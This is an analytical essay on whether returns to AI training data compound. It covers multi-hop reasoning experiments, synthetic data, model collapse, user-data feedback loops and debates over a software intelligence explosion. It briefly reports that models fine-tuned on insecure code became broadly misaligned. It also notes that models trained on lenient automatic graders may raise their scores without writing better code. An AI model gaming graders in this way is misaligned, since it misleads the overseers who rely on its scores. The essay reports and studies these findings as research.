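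Larger models seem to do better. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, reached high accuracy on two-step puzzles after seeing 20 worked examples that never mentioned the bridge. Balesni and colleagues found signs that the gap between answering immediately and writing out the reasoning first narrows as models grow, though larger models may have memorised more of the answers.

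### Training for much longer

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers far beyond the point where they fitted their training data. The models eventually learned to join facts in their weights, an example of grokking, in which a model begins to generalise long after it has memorised its examples. They could compare facts (such as working out which of two people is older) even on examples unlike those in training, but they could not chain facts together on such examples.

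Later work is consistent with this limit. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models joined facts reliably when the second step resembled those in the training examples and always failed when it didn't. Their lower layers found the bridge in both cases, but their upper layers had mostly learned to answer unfamiliar second steps on their own, not as part of a chain. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) casts doubt on how much prolonged training adds. It found that models follow the same reasoning path on familiar data before and after grokking, and that the ability to join facts carried over to new facts less well than expected.

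Two studies changed the model or the data:

- *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, the equivalent of "Hay is Hay". In artificial tasks, this was enough for models to join facts that they had never seen joined.
- Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built models that run their text through the same layers twice, so that the second pass can look up the second fact. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained only to predict answers. When they trained on every token, as language models do, accuracy rose and then declined, even though the models could still recall both facts.

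These experiments are small and artificial, but they bear on how the number of training examples needed to join facts grows with the number of facts. Suppose a model can use a fact in any chain once it has seen the fact in one or two chains. A developer with n facts would then need roughly n worked examples for the model to join about n² possible pairs, which would favour compounding. If every pair needed its own example, the number of examples would grow as fast as the number of pairs. Wang's results point towards the first case for facts that appear in some chains during training, but most facts on the web may appear in none.

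### Facts that work in one direction

Written reasoning solves much of the two-step problem, since Balesni's models answered well when they could write out their steps. It helps less with the "reversal curse", which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that give B and ask for A. In their best-known example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, often couldn't name her son. On similar questions about celebrities, it was right 79% of the time when asked for the parent and 33% when asked for the child.

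A model can't write down a fact it can't recall. If the training data contains only "Hay was born in Showing", a model asked who was born in Showing may never produce the name Hay, so it can't use that fact in its reasoning. The model learns each fact in one direction, so it can join several facts only if it learned each one in the direction the question requires.

A fair test of whether a model can reverse a fact has to use the inverse relation, according to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026). If Ann is Bob's mother, for example, the reverse is that Bob is Ann's child. The paper studies masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a text rather than always predicting from left to right. The reversal curse is weaker in these models, which suggests that next-token training causes part of the problem.

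More text helps a model recall a fact in reverse only if it's the right kind. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) reports that, in earlier experiments, paraphrasing a sentence didn't help, but training on all or part of the sentence in reverse did. Developers may get some of this benefit without extra work, because a large web collection states many well-known facts in both directions. Obscure facts, the ones most likely to lead to something new, may appear only once.

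### Evidence scattered across documents

Models do better when many documents give partial evidence about the same thing. In a 2024 study, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements of the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. No single document contained enough information to identify the city, though three distances together usually would. The models could still say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances in the prompt.

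This is synergy in the sense defined earlier. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes the general result as learning a concept from data points that each only partly identify it. The ability is called out-of-context reasoning because the model uses training data that isn't in its prompt. Treutlein's team also found it unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complex structures.

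Later results show that the effect can be broad. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) lists several, including a model that learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds and then behaved in other contexts too as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Other models trained on insecure code or risky financial advice became misaligned in unrelated areas.

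Models can do this but fail to join two simple facts about Russ and Hay. One plausible explanation is that the distances all push the model's parameters towards representing the unnamed city as Paris, and ordinary training adds up such pushes. In the chain, nothing pushes the model to link Russ with Showing, because doing so doesn't make any document easier to predict. If that's right, training combines evidence about one thing fairly well, but it won't by itself work out what follows from facts about two different things.

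### Writing the missing links

A developer can also join facts before training by having a model write out the connections. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, used GPT-4 Turbo to list the people, places and ideas in each of 265 articles and short books, and then to write about how pairs and triples of them were related. They generated 455 million tokens of new text from 1.3 million original tokens, or 350 for each original one.

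They then trained Llama 3 8B on the new text and gave it 4,609 four-way multiple-choice questions about the articles, without access to them. Its score rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original articles instead lowered the score slightly, and training on paraphrases helped much less than training on the generated text. When the models could search the articles while answering, the original model scored 60.4% and the one trained on the generated text scored 62.6%. The training therefore added 16.7 points without search but only about 2 with it.

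Returns to the generated text diminished, with each tenfold increase in text adding about the same number of points over most of the range. Rewriting everything this way would also be very expensive. At 350 generated tokens per original token, rewriting 15 trillion tokens of web text would produce more than 5,000 trillion.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether a model can join facts from separate sources, because every generated text was about a single article. To show that the knowledge carries across articles, the researchers give one example, in which the model compared a journalist's commentary on American dentistry with his commentary on the film *Fight Club*.

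Their mathematical model of the process is more relevant. It treats knowledge as a network in which each stated fact is a one-way link between two things. Training on the original text teaches only the stated links, while the generated text gradually adds every link that follows from a chain of them. In their example, with 100 things and 3% of possible links stated, the formula for large networks implies that chains connect about 88% of all pairs. More generated text can't add the remaining pairs, because no chain of stated links connects them.

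A new source can raise the limit, though. Suppose each source states an average of 0.75 links per thing, with no overlap between sources. In a large network, one source allows almost no deductions. Two sources connect about 34% of pairs, three connect 73% and four connect 88%. The gain from each added source is close to zero for the first, then about 34, 39 and 16 percentage points. The gains rise at first, as they did in the network of skills, and then fall because few unconnected pairs remain. This calculation assumes that something writes out all the chains. It also assumes that every link is equally useful, which is surely false.

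### Linking documents at the scale of pretraining

Some of the same researchers later applied the idea to pretraining in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They first trained a model with 3 billion parameters on ordinary text. They then found pairs of documents on similar subjects, such as a research paper and a program that implements it, and trained the model to write the second document when given the first. Finally, they used it to generate a large collection of documents and trained a new model from scratch on the real and generated text together.

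They compared this with training the same model on repeated real text for the same number of tokens, and with training it on far more real text. Accuracy is the average over six question-answering tests.

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Real text available (tokens) | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Generated text (tokens) | 75 billion | 125 billion |
| Total training (tokens) | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
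| Accuracy with repeated real text | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Gain from adding generated text | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Gain from using far more real text | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Generated documents with factual errors | 15.1% | 8.7% |

The generated text produced 42% as much gain as extra real text in the smaller run and 48% as much in the larger one. No outside model supplied new knowledge, so the gain must have come from learning more from the same documents. But doubling the generated text to 250 billion tokens in the larger run gave worse results on all but one of the tests.

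The comparison held the number of training tokens constant, but it didn't count the computation used to make the new text. Generating it took 2,500 hours on Nvidia B200 chips for the smaller run and 4,200 for the larger one. Training one model took 11,000 hours at the smaller scale and 59,000 at the larger, but on a different chip, Google's TPU v5p, so the hours aren't directly comparable. The search for similar documents took up to 155 million hours on ordinary processors at the larger scale.

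It's also unclear how much of the gain came from links between documents. The baseline repeated its real text 20 times, well beyond the four or so passes that were nearly as good as fresh text in Muennighoff's experiments, so any reasonable new text might have helped. None of the tests was designed to require facts from two documents. The researchers also paired documents for their similarity, so the method is unlikely to connect two fields that don't already share a subject. A better test would use questions that each require two facts found only in separate documents, and compare generated text that links those documents with an equal amount that doesn't.

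### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson argued that the published literature contains "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning conclusions that follow from papers nobody has read together. In his main example, some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that blood tends to be more viscous in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow in the cold. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial published in 1989 found that it helped patients with one form of the condition.

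His method, now called literature-based discovery, has the same structure as the question about Russ. Fish oil thins the blood, and thinner blood relieves Raynaud's. But nobody had asked whether fish oil helps with Raynaud's. When someone asks where Russ's spouse was born, the question supplies the starting point and the kind of answer required. Someone looking for a discovery has to choose which facts to put together, and a million facts form about 500 billion pairs. If a model wrote 500 tokens about each pair, it would produce 250 trillion tokens, about 17 times as many as Llama 3 trained on, and most of them would be about pairs with no connection.

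Since 2023, Dwarkesh Patel has asked several AI researchers why language models, which have read far more than any person, have made so few connections of this kind. He argues that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised as much would notice some. The experiments above suggest that models fail to combine facts for at least three reasons. They often can't combine them without writing out the steps, they often can't recall a fact in the reverse of the order they learned it, and they usually write about a pair of facts only if someone asks. Better training or more computation should reduce each of these problems.

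The other explanation is that there may be little worth finding. Swanson's example stands out partly because it's unusual. Many implied connections are trivial, others are false because one of the original papers was wrong, and scientists may have already found the obvious ones. Confirming a medical connection also takes a trial. As in Weitzman's theory of growth, the shortage may be in the capacity to test ideas rather than in ideas. In that case, a model that joined facts perfectly would mostly produce a long list of plausible guesses, and combining sources would add little until someone tested them.

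These explanations make different predictions, and researchers could separate them by testing a model on discoveries that people have already made. They could train it only on text published before the discovery and then check four abilities in order:

1. It can recall each of the facts separately.
2. It can draw the conclusion when both facts are in the prompt.
3. It can answer the question when the prompt contains neither fact.
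4. It can propose the connection, and rank it above the false ones, when nobody asks about it.

A model that fails the first step has a problem with recall, and one that fails any later step has a problem with combining facts. If a model passes all four steps on past discoveries but finds nothing valuable in today's literature, there is probably little left in that literature to combine. Most of the experiments in this section test the second and third steps, so they provide little evidence about the fourth.

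Mathematics offers a partial answer, because checking a proof doesn't require a laboratory. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. That is useful, and close to what Swanson had in mind, but the model had found existing answers rather than combining facts to derive new ones.

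In 2026, AI systems also produced proofs of results that nobody had published. Since a proof follows from axioms and earlier theorems, these results show that, at least in mathematics, the existing literature implied valuable conclusions that people had missed, and that models can reach some of them.

These proofs are much weaker evidence that training data compounds. The models wrote long chains of reasoning, so the proofs don't show that facts combine in the weights. People usually chose the problems, so the models didn't have to pass the fourth test. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check many of the answers, so the gains may have come from that training rather than from wide reading. A new proof can also rely entirely on techniques from one branch of mathematics. To test whether these results support the compounding hypothesis,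 a developer would have to compare models with the same mathematical training but different amounts of other data, and see whether those trained on more data proved more.

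## Do better models produce data that speeds up later gains?

When a model finds a new proof, a developer can add it to the training data for the next model, which may then be able to prove more. Developers can also use programs that pass their tests and conversations in which a user corrects a mistake. If better models produce enough of this data, progress could speed up over time even though each unit of data adds less than the one before.

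### How strong the loop has to be

Suppose that the rate at which a developer gains data depends on how much it already has:

dD/dt = s × D^a

D is the amount of data, dD/dt is the amount added per unit of time, s sets the pace, and a measures the strength of the feedback. In the table, D starts at 1 and s is 1.

| Time | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
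| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | Unbounded |
| 10 | 36 | 22,000 | – |

When a is 0.5, the solution is (1 + t/2)², so data keeps growing, but each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. When a is 1, the solution is e^t, and every doubling takes the same time, as with compound interest. When a is 1.5, the solution is 1/(1 − t/2)², and each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something the equation leaves out would have to slow growth before then.

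To connect this to earlier results, suppose that capability grows as D^0.28 and that a model's output of useful data grows as its capability to the power q. Then a is 0.28q, and growth accelerates only if q is more than about 3.6. Because doubling capability takes about 12 times as much data, a model twice as capable must produce data more than about 12 times as fast for the next doubling to take less time than the last.

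The scale we use for capability doesn't matter here, because squaring every capability score would double the 0.28 and halve q, leaving their product unchanged. The minimum q does depend on the estimate of the data exponent. With Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of 0.366, q has to exceed 2.7, and with Huang's 0.126 it has to exceed 7.9.

The equation rests on several generous assumptions: all new data is equally useful, however much it repeats the old; data never goes out of date; and developers retrain their models continuously, with enough computing power to use all their data. Holding s constant, however, is too strict. If developers spend more on producing data every year, s grows, and in the long run data grows 1/(1 − a) times as fast as s, provided that a is below 1. When q is 2, a is 0.56, so 10% annual growth in s leads to steady data growth of about 23% a year, even though the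 loop is too weak to make growth accelerate.

Several improvements at once could make q large, because their exponents add. If a model twice as capable attracted twice as many users, got twice as much data from each, and doubled the share of that data worth training on, q would be 3. If it also needed less compute to run, the same chips could run more copies, and q would be even higher.

### Data from users

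A product that learns from its users can improve as more people use it, and the improvement may attract more users. Search engines offer the best evidence on this loop because they have collected clicks for decades. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, for a year. People who search for a term early may differ from those who search for it later, so the researchers counted only changes in clicks that came from Bing changing its top result.

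Each doubling in searches for a term raised the share of people who clicked the top result by roughly half a percentage point. By the study's estimate, access to Google's data would raise Bing's overall click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. Bing has about 11% of the market in the study's model, so this small gain would take about nine times its current data.

If people searched in proportion to the click rate, nine times the data would bring in 5.5% more searches, which would put a at about 0.02. Even that may be too high. Allcott and colleagues paid some Google users to switch to Bing, and for part of the group they reversed the order of Bing's results. The reversal cut Bing's market share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, though the margin of error includes no effect. Adding the feedback from data to their model of the market strengthened the effects of other changes on market share by only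 about 1%. They call this part of their work speculative because it needs strong assumptions and rests on search terms that were new to Bing.

The average combines very different results for common and rare searches. *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz ran 5,000 searches with the same algorithm but 12 different amounts of user data, from 0.1% of what it had to all of it. Assessors rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine had produced them. On popular searches, Cliqz was about as good as Google. More data hardly improved those results, but it substantially improved the results for rare searches, which made up 74% of traffic. A chatbot also gets many unusual requests, so its developer might keep learning from users for longer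 than the average for search suggests.

Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, also provide some evidence from Yahoo's search engine records that having more data on each user makes learning across users more efficient. They warn that studies that ignore this effect may underestimate the advantages of scale. But the loop also requires better results to bring in more data, and Allcott's experiment suggests that this link is weak.

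Economic theory gives a reason to expect such loops to fade. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's 2021 growth model, firms collect data as a by-product of business and use it to make better predictions, which raise output and generate more data. But predictions can't get better than perfect, so Farboodi and Veldkamp conclude that accumulating data can't sustain long-run growth by itself. Hagiu and Wright's 2023 model of competition covers both firms that pool data across customers and firms that learn about each customer separately. In both cases, the value of a firm's lead in data depends on the shape of its learning curve.

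When data compounds a firm's lead over its competitors, progress can slow. Klein and colleagues describe a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which user data makes innovation cheaper. The leading firm can copy a smaller rival's improvement at lower cost, so the rival doesn't invest in one. Facing no threat, the leader also innovates less, and the product improves more slowly.

### Solutions that a checker can verify

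In reinforcement learning with automatic checking, better models produce more data because they succeed more often. The table uses the 20-step task again, in which a model has to get every step right and its mistakes per step halve whenever its data grows 12-fold. Growth slows unless the output of correct solutions rises about 12-fold from one row to the next.

| Steps it gets right | Correct solutions per million attempts | Increase over the row above | Share of accepted solutions that are correct, if the checker passes 1% of wrong ones |
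|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37 | – | 0.4% |
| 80% | 11,500 | 315 times | 54% |
| 90% | 122,000 | 10.5 times | 93% |
| 95% | 358,000 | 2.9 times | 98% |
| 97.5% | 603,000 | 1.7 times | 99% |

Between the first two rows, output rises 315-fold and growth accelerates sharply. The next increase in output is slightly too small to sustain that acceleration, and the later ones are far too small, because a model that usually succeeds can't succeed much more often. Returns therefore increase briefly, then diminish.

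The last column shows why the burst may be hard to use. At 60%, almost every solution that a slightly imperfect checker accepts is wrong, so the model would mostly learn to produce wrong solutions that pass. Verified solutions contribute most to growth when the model rarely succeeds, which is also when the checker has to be nearly perfect.

A developer can try to start a new burst by setting harder problems, but a 40-step solution takes about twice as much computation to write as a 20-step one. If the developer always sets problems that the model solves half the time, the amount of verified text per unit of computation stays about the same as the model improves. The loop then speeds up later gains only if the model learns more per token from solutions to harder problems, or if it comes to need less computation to run.

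Harder problems probably teach more. Tom Davidson, in an essay for Forethought, points out that it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it, so people can build environments for tasks they couldn't do themselves. This lets a model produce data better than any person could write, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games. Davidson also notes that models now often take hundreds or thousands of steps before they receive a reward. Grading the intermediate steps would yield much more data per task, though he expects this to be a large one-time gain.

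The supply of problems and checkers is another limit. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites the company Mechanize's account of how it builds environments, in which one engineer spends a week fixing one failure seen in a leading model. At that rate, the supply of environments grows only as fast as the number of engineers. If models could build the environments, the supply would also grow with the models' number and skill, and q could be much larger.

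Reed doubts that models can judge their own progress well enough. He cites evidence that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. A model trained on such grades might improve its score without getting better at writing code that people want to use.

Developers already rely on this kind of production, as their spending shows. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from an AI news site, reports that most research and development computing goes to producing data and to internal research rather than to final training runs. Some guesses put data generation alone at about 20%. This spending raises s, so it speeds up progress whether or not the loop is strong enough to accelerate.

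### Filtering and rewriting

Models can also select and rewrite text that people have already written. Penedo and colleagues had a language model grade about 460,000 web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to grade the rest of their collection. On the MMLU exam questions, a model trained on 38 billion tokens of the selected text did about as well as one trained on 300 billion tokens of another open collection. In 2024, Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages in other styles, such as questions and answers. A model trained on both the original and rewritten text reached the same performance about three times as fast as one trained on the original text alone.

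These gains are large, but better models can't repeat them indefinitely, because no grader can select pages better than the best ones in the collection. If perfect selection would make the average token eight times as useful and today's grader already makes it six times as useful, better graders can add at most another third.

Similarly, rewriting a page can make a fact easier to learn, but it can't add a fact that neither the page nor the rewriting model contains. A checker, by contrast, adds new information. For example, running a program shows the developer whether it works, which nobody may have known beforehand.

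### Model collapse

Training on text that models wrote can also make later models worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later model on text generated by the one before it. Over several generations, the output became repetitive and then meaningless, an effect they called model collapse.

The main cause is that rare things disappear. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions some fact, and each model writes a thousand documents for its successor. Even if the model copies the original frequencies perfectly on average, there is a 37% chance that none of its documents will mention the fact, in which case neither the next model nor any later one can learn it. Each generation also adds its own errors, which its successor learns as if they were true.

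Sensible developers would not replace all their original data in every generation. Shumailov's team found only minor deterioration when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that keeping all the original data, along with the text generated in every round, prevents collapse. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaces old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its original value when data accumulates.

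Later results are more mixed. Accumulating data means training on a larger collection every time, which a fixed computing budget doesn't allow. Kazdan and colleagues (2024) tested training on a fixed-size sample from the growing collection and found that models slowly got worse. Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) studied a regression problem in which as little as 1% synthetic data stopped larger training sets from improving the model. This is consistent with Gerstgrasser's result, because error can stop falling without growing out of control.

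Gains can compound only if later models improve, and avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee that. In Gerstgrasser's proof, the error stays bounded, but every later model is slightly worse than the first. A loop that feeds a model its own unchecked output therefore produces no gain to compound. Selecting which outputs to train on can change this. Feng and colleagues (2024) found that even an imperfect checker could prevent collapse in experiments on a mathematical prediction task and on summarising news. This suggests that verified solutions are a better source of growth than raw generated text.

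### Experience from many copies

A developer could also train one model on what thousands of deployed copies have done. Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI could learn from more than 300 years of experience. Copies of a model could gather experience even faster. Thousands of them could practise a new technique at the same time and pool the results, gaining ten years' practice while the technique is still new, which no person could do.

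Pooling the experience of many copies greatly increases the quantity of data, but the gains depend on how much that experience overlaps. If 1,000 copies do similar work and capability grows as D^0.28, the pooled model is only about seven times as capable as one that learned from a single copy. Copies working in 1,000 different jobs would also broaden what the data covers. Search engines already pool experience from all their users, and Klein's results suggest that they gain a lot on rare requests and very little on common ones.

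Reed thinks this channel is necessary for most skills, but slow. Programmers leave their actual work online as code, while most other jobs leave only descriptions and advice. His example is the card game Dominion, which Anthropic's model Claude can discuss well but doesn't play well. He thinks a better learning algorithm wouldn't help, because the data it would need doesn't exist.

Reed also doesn't think a simulation could fill the gap, because customers reveal whether they want a product only when someone offers it to them. A developer would therefore have to deploy its models widely and persuade customers to share the results. If Reed is right, the loop could still be strong, since better models would win more work and collect more data, but it could run no faster than businesses adopt AI.

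Customers may also refuse to share their data. Davidson observes that AI companies currently win business by promising never to train on a customer's data, because that data gives many firms their advantage over rivals. He suggests that an AI company could pay a high price for the data or train a separate model for each customer under an exclusive agreement. Separate models would protect customers, but they would also prevent pooling, because each would learn from only one firm's experience.

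### Would a shortage of data stop an intelligence explosion?

Davidson's essay is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster while the number of chips stays fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the case for expecting one. It estimates that software improvements halve the computation needed for a given result about every six months, and that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Once AI systems do the research, better software increases the research effort, and this feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

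This loop doesn't require more data, because the improvements get the same capability from less computation and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Data quality is a bigger concern. Davidson accepts that much of the measured improvement may come from better data, a possibility the next section examines. He therefore looks at two costs that would arise once AI systems matched human researchers.

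The first is the human-quality ceiling. So far, developers have improved their data mostly by drawing on what people already know, such as by filtering out poor text and paying experts for demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models. Above the level of the best experts, there are no human examples to draw on, so AI systems would have to create better ones themselves. One way is to let a model think about a problem for a long time, then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. Davidson thinks this would work but would be harder than copying experts.

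The second is what he calls the paradigm tax. Today's models understand transformers largely because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. If an AI system invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it. Adding a few papers about it to the next training run wouldn't help much, because models need far more examples than people do. The system would have to write a large and varied body of text about the new technique, which takes computation that researchers don't have to use today.

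Davidson thinks the steps would still get shorter, because each delay lengthens them all by about the same proportion. In Forethought's example, AI takes 4 months to get somewhat above human level and 1 more to reach superintelligence. A data shortage stretches these steps to 6 months and 1.5 months. Davidson would be surprised if the two delays more than doubled the total time.

### Is the cost the same at every stage?

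The conclusion follows if a data shortage lengthens every step by the same factor, but a rising factor could reverse it. The table gives the length of each step in months. Without a shortage, each step would take three-quarters as long as the one before. The shortage makes the first step take 1.5 times as long.

| Step | No shortage | Same cost at every step | Cost disappears after two steps | Cost rises 20% per step | Cost rises 40% per step |
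|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 16.2 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 6.8 | 14.6 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 13.1 | 20.8 |

Progress stops accelerating if the multiple grows by more than a third at each step. In Davidson's example, where the second step takes a quarter as long as the first, the multiple would have to more than quadruple to stop the acceleration. His argument therefore holds up well if the loop is very strong, but much less well if the loop is barely strong enough to accelerate progress.

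The penalty from losing human data will probably rise at first, because human data won't lose its value all at once when AI systems reach human level. People will still be able to write problems that they can check but not solve, and Davidson expects human experts to contribute until fairly deep into the process. The first step beyond human level would then incur only part of the penalty, and later steps would incur more. Once human data no longer helps at all, the penalty would stop rising for this reason, and Davidson's claim that it is the same at each step becomes much more plausible.

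Checking could keep getting harder after that. A proof checker is reliable however advanced the proof, and a program's speed is easy to measure, but it is much harder to tell whether a research plan is good, and the answer may come only after a long experiment. Reed's objection that AI systems can't easily grade work on tasks they don't yet understand applies here. Davidson replies that AI companies have direct access to the AI research in question, so they can see where a model fails and design training for it. His reply is strong for engineering tasks, which give quick results, but weaker for research judgement.

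The paradigm tax stays about the same if every step replaces about the same share of existing techniques, because each step then requires a similar amount of new text. It rises if later techniques are more complicated. Davidson expects it to disappear once models can master an idea from a few examples, as in the fourth column. But that requires a large improvement in how models learn, and he says it is unclear how much language models' data efficiency has improved so far.

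Davidson also considers the possibility that data quality gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the human ceiling. The past rate of progress would then already include a yearly slowdown that ends at the ceiling, so later progress would be faster than past trends suggest. He thinks an abrupt change is more likely, because copying what experts know is a different activity from creating something better. He adds that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which he thinks is plausible, the effect of reaching the ceiling is probably small.

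All of this assumes that progress would accelerate if data were no obstacle. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, doubts it. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback from AI self-improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If he is right, each step takes longer than the last even with unlimited data, and a constant delay added to each step makes them all longer still.

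Davidson has changed his estimate of the loop's strength. In September 2026 he wrote that some new algorithms work well only in very large training runs, and that this could very plausibly block an intelligence explosion. Past progress may have depended on growing computation, which a software-only loop wouldn't have. By November, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thought the effect was probably small. He guesses that AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, which leaves little time for computation to grow between measurements and inflate the results.

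Companies could replace that guess with a measurement. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, argues for publishing the relevant data, which AI companies now keep to themselves. The most useful figures for testing the claim about equal costs would be how much computation a company uses to produce training data for each successive model, and how much each model improves as a result.

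## What does the record of AI progress since 2019 show?

Since 2019, developers have added larger web crawls, human feedback, expert demonstrations and automatically checked tasks to their training data, and models have improved faster since about 2024 than before. If returns to data compound, the effect should be visible in this record. But developers also bought far more chips and improved their methods over the same years, so a forecaster has to separate these causes before concluding anything about data.

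### Old models and new data

The small training experiments cited in the introduction are the most direct attempt to separate them. They attributed a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers picked a published model recipe (a design together with its training settings), from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public text collection, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained the recipes on the collections in different pairings and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

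Data contributed a 1.51-fold gain a year and models a 1.24-fold gain. This adds up to 3.6 doublings from data and 1.9 from models, so data contributed a little under twice as much.

Better data and better models don't seem to have strengthened each other. The researchers could explain 88% of the variation in scores by adding a fixed effect for each recipe to one for each collection. The other 12% includes noise, because they trained each combination in that comparison only once. The efficiency figures even suggest some overlap between the gains. Independent gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold, but moving from the 2019 recipe and collection to the 2025 pair gave a total gain of about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

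However, the 88% figure compares models with data, while the compounding hypothesis compares one data source with another. The experiment provides little evidence about that hypothesis because each newer collection replaced the older one instead of being added to it. Most of the collections are also different selections from Common Crawl, so the 12.0-fold gain mainly measures how much better people became at choosing pages from a single source. The researchers point out that this improvement can't go on forever.

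The exception is the Pile, a collection from 22 sources that include medical papers, code, legal opinions, patents and parliamentary proceedings. It did much worse than OpenWebText, which contains only about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Someone who thought returns compound strongly would have expected the Pile to do better.

The result is weaker than it looks, though. Patents probably do little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The largest training runs used 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), about 1/59,000 of what Chinchilla used. That is enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on about 17 billion tokens, or less than a billion from each of the 22 sources if they had equal shares. Since models may need a minimum number of examples before they can combine two kinds of data, these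 runs might be too short to show any benefit from doing so. The researchers also had to extrapolate to get the Pile's figure, and they expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs.

Scale could change the main result too. A small model has limited capacity, so it gains a lot from careful filtering, while a large one can also learn from mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large model has to train on it dozens of times. The researchers therefore suspect that data improvements matter less for frontier models. They also think that small runs miss much of the value of model improvements, because many of those improvements are meant to keep very large runs stable. They didn't test expert demonstrations, machine-written text or reinforcement learning, which have produced much of the recent progress.

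### How much of software progress is data?

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into more computation and better software, meaning anything that reduces the computation needed to reach a given capability. A review of the evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found central estimates of software progress ranging from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. The review's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

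These estimates come from comparing released models, and a few unusual models can distort them. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of about 244 million in a year.

According to an Epoch AI article, new algorithms are unlikely to explain a 10-fold annual gain, because the designs of leading models have changed too little. The article gives two other explanations, better data and a few innovations that help more at larger scales.

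He relies on the researcher Beren Millidge's argument about better data. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often machine-written text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Millidge's example is Qwen3, which has almost the same design as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. He thinks nearly all of the difference comes from Qwen3's larger and better-targeted data. He offers this as an impression from experience, and accepts that part of the gain is like that of a pupil drilled for one particular exam.

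Gundlach and colleagues found evidence for the other explanation by training old and new designs side by side. With 10¹⁵ operations, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that preceded it, and with 3 × 10¹⁶ it was 26 times as efficient. A forecaster who ignored this effect of scale would credit new ideas with gains that came from running an old idea on more chips. The pattern is clear at small scales, but Gundlach's team had to extrapolate it by about five orders of magnitude to reach the size of leading models.

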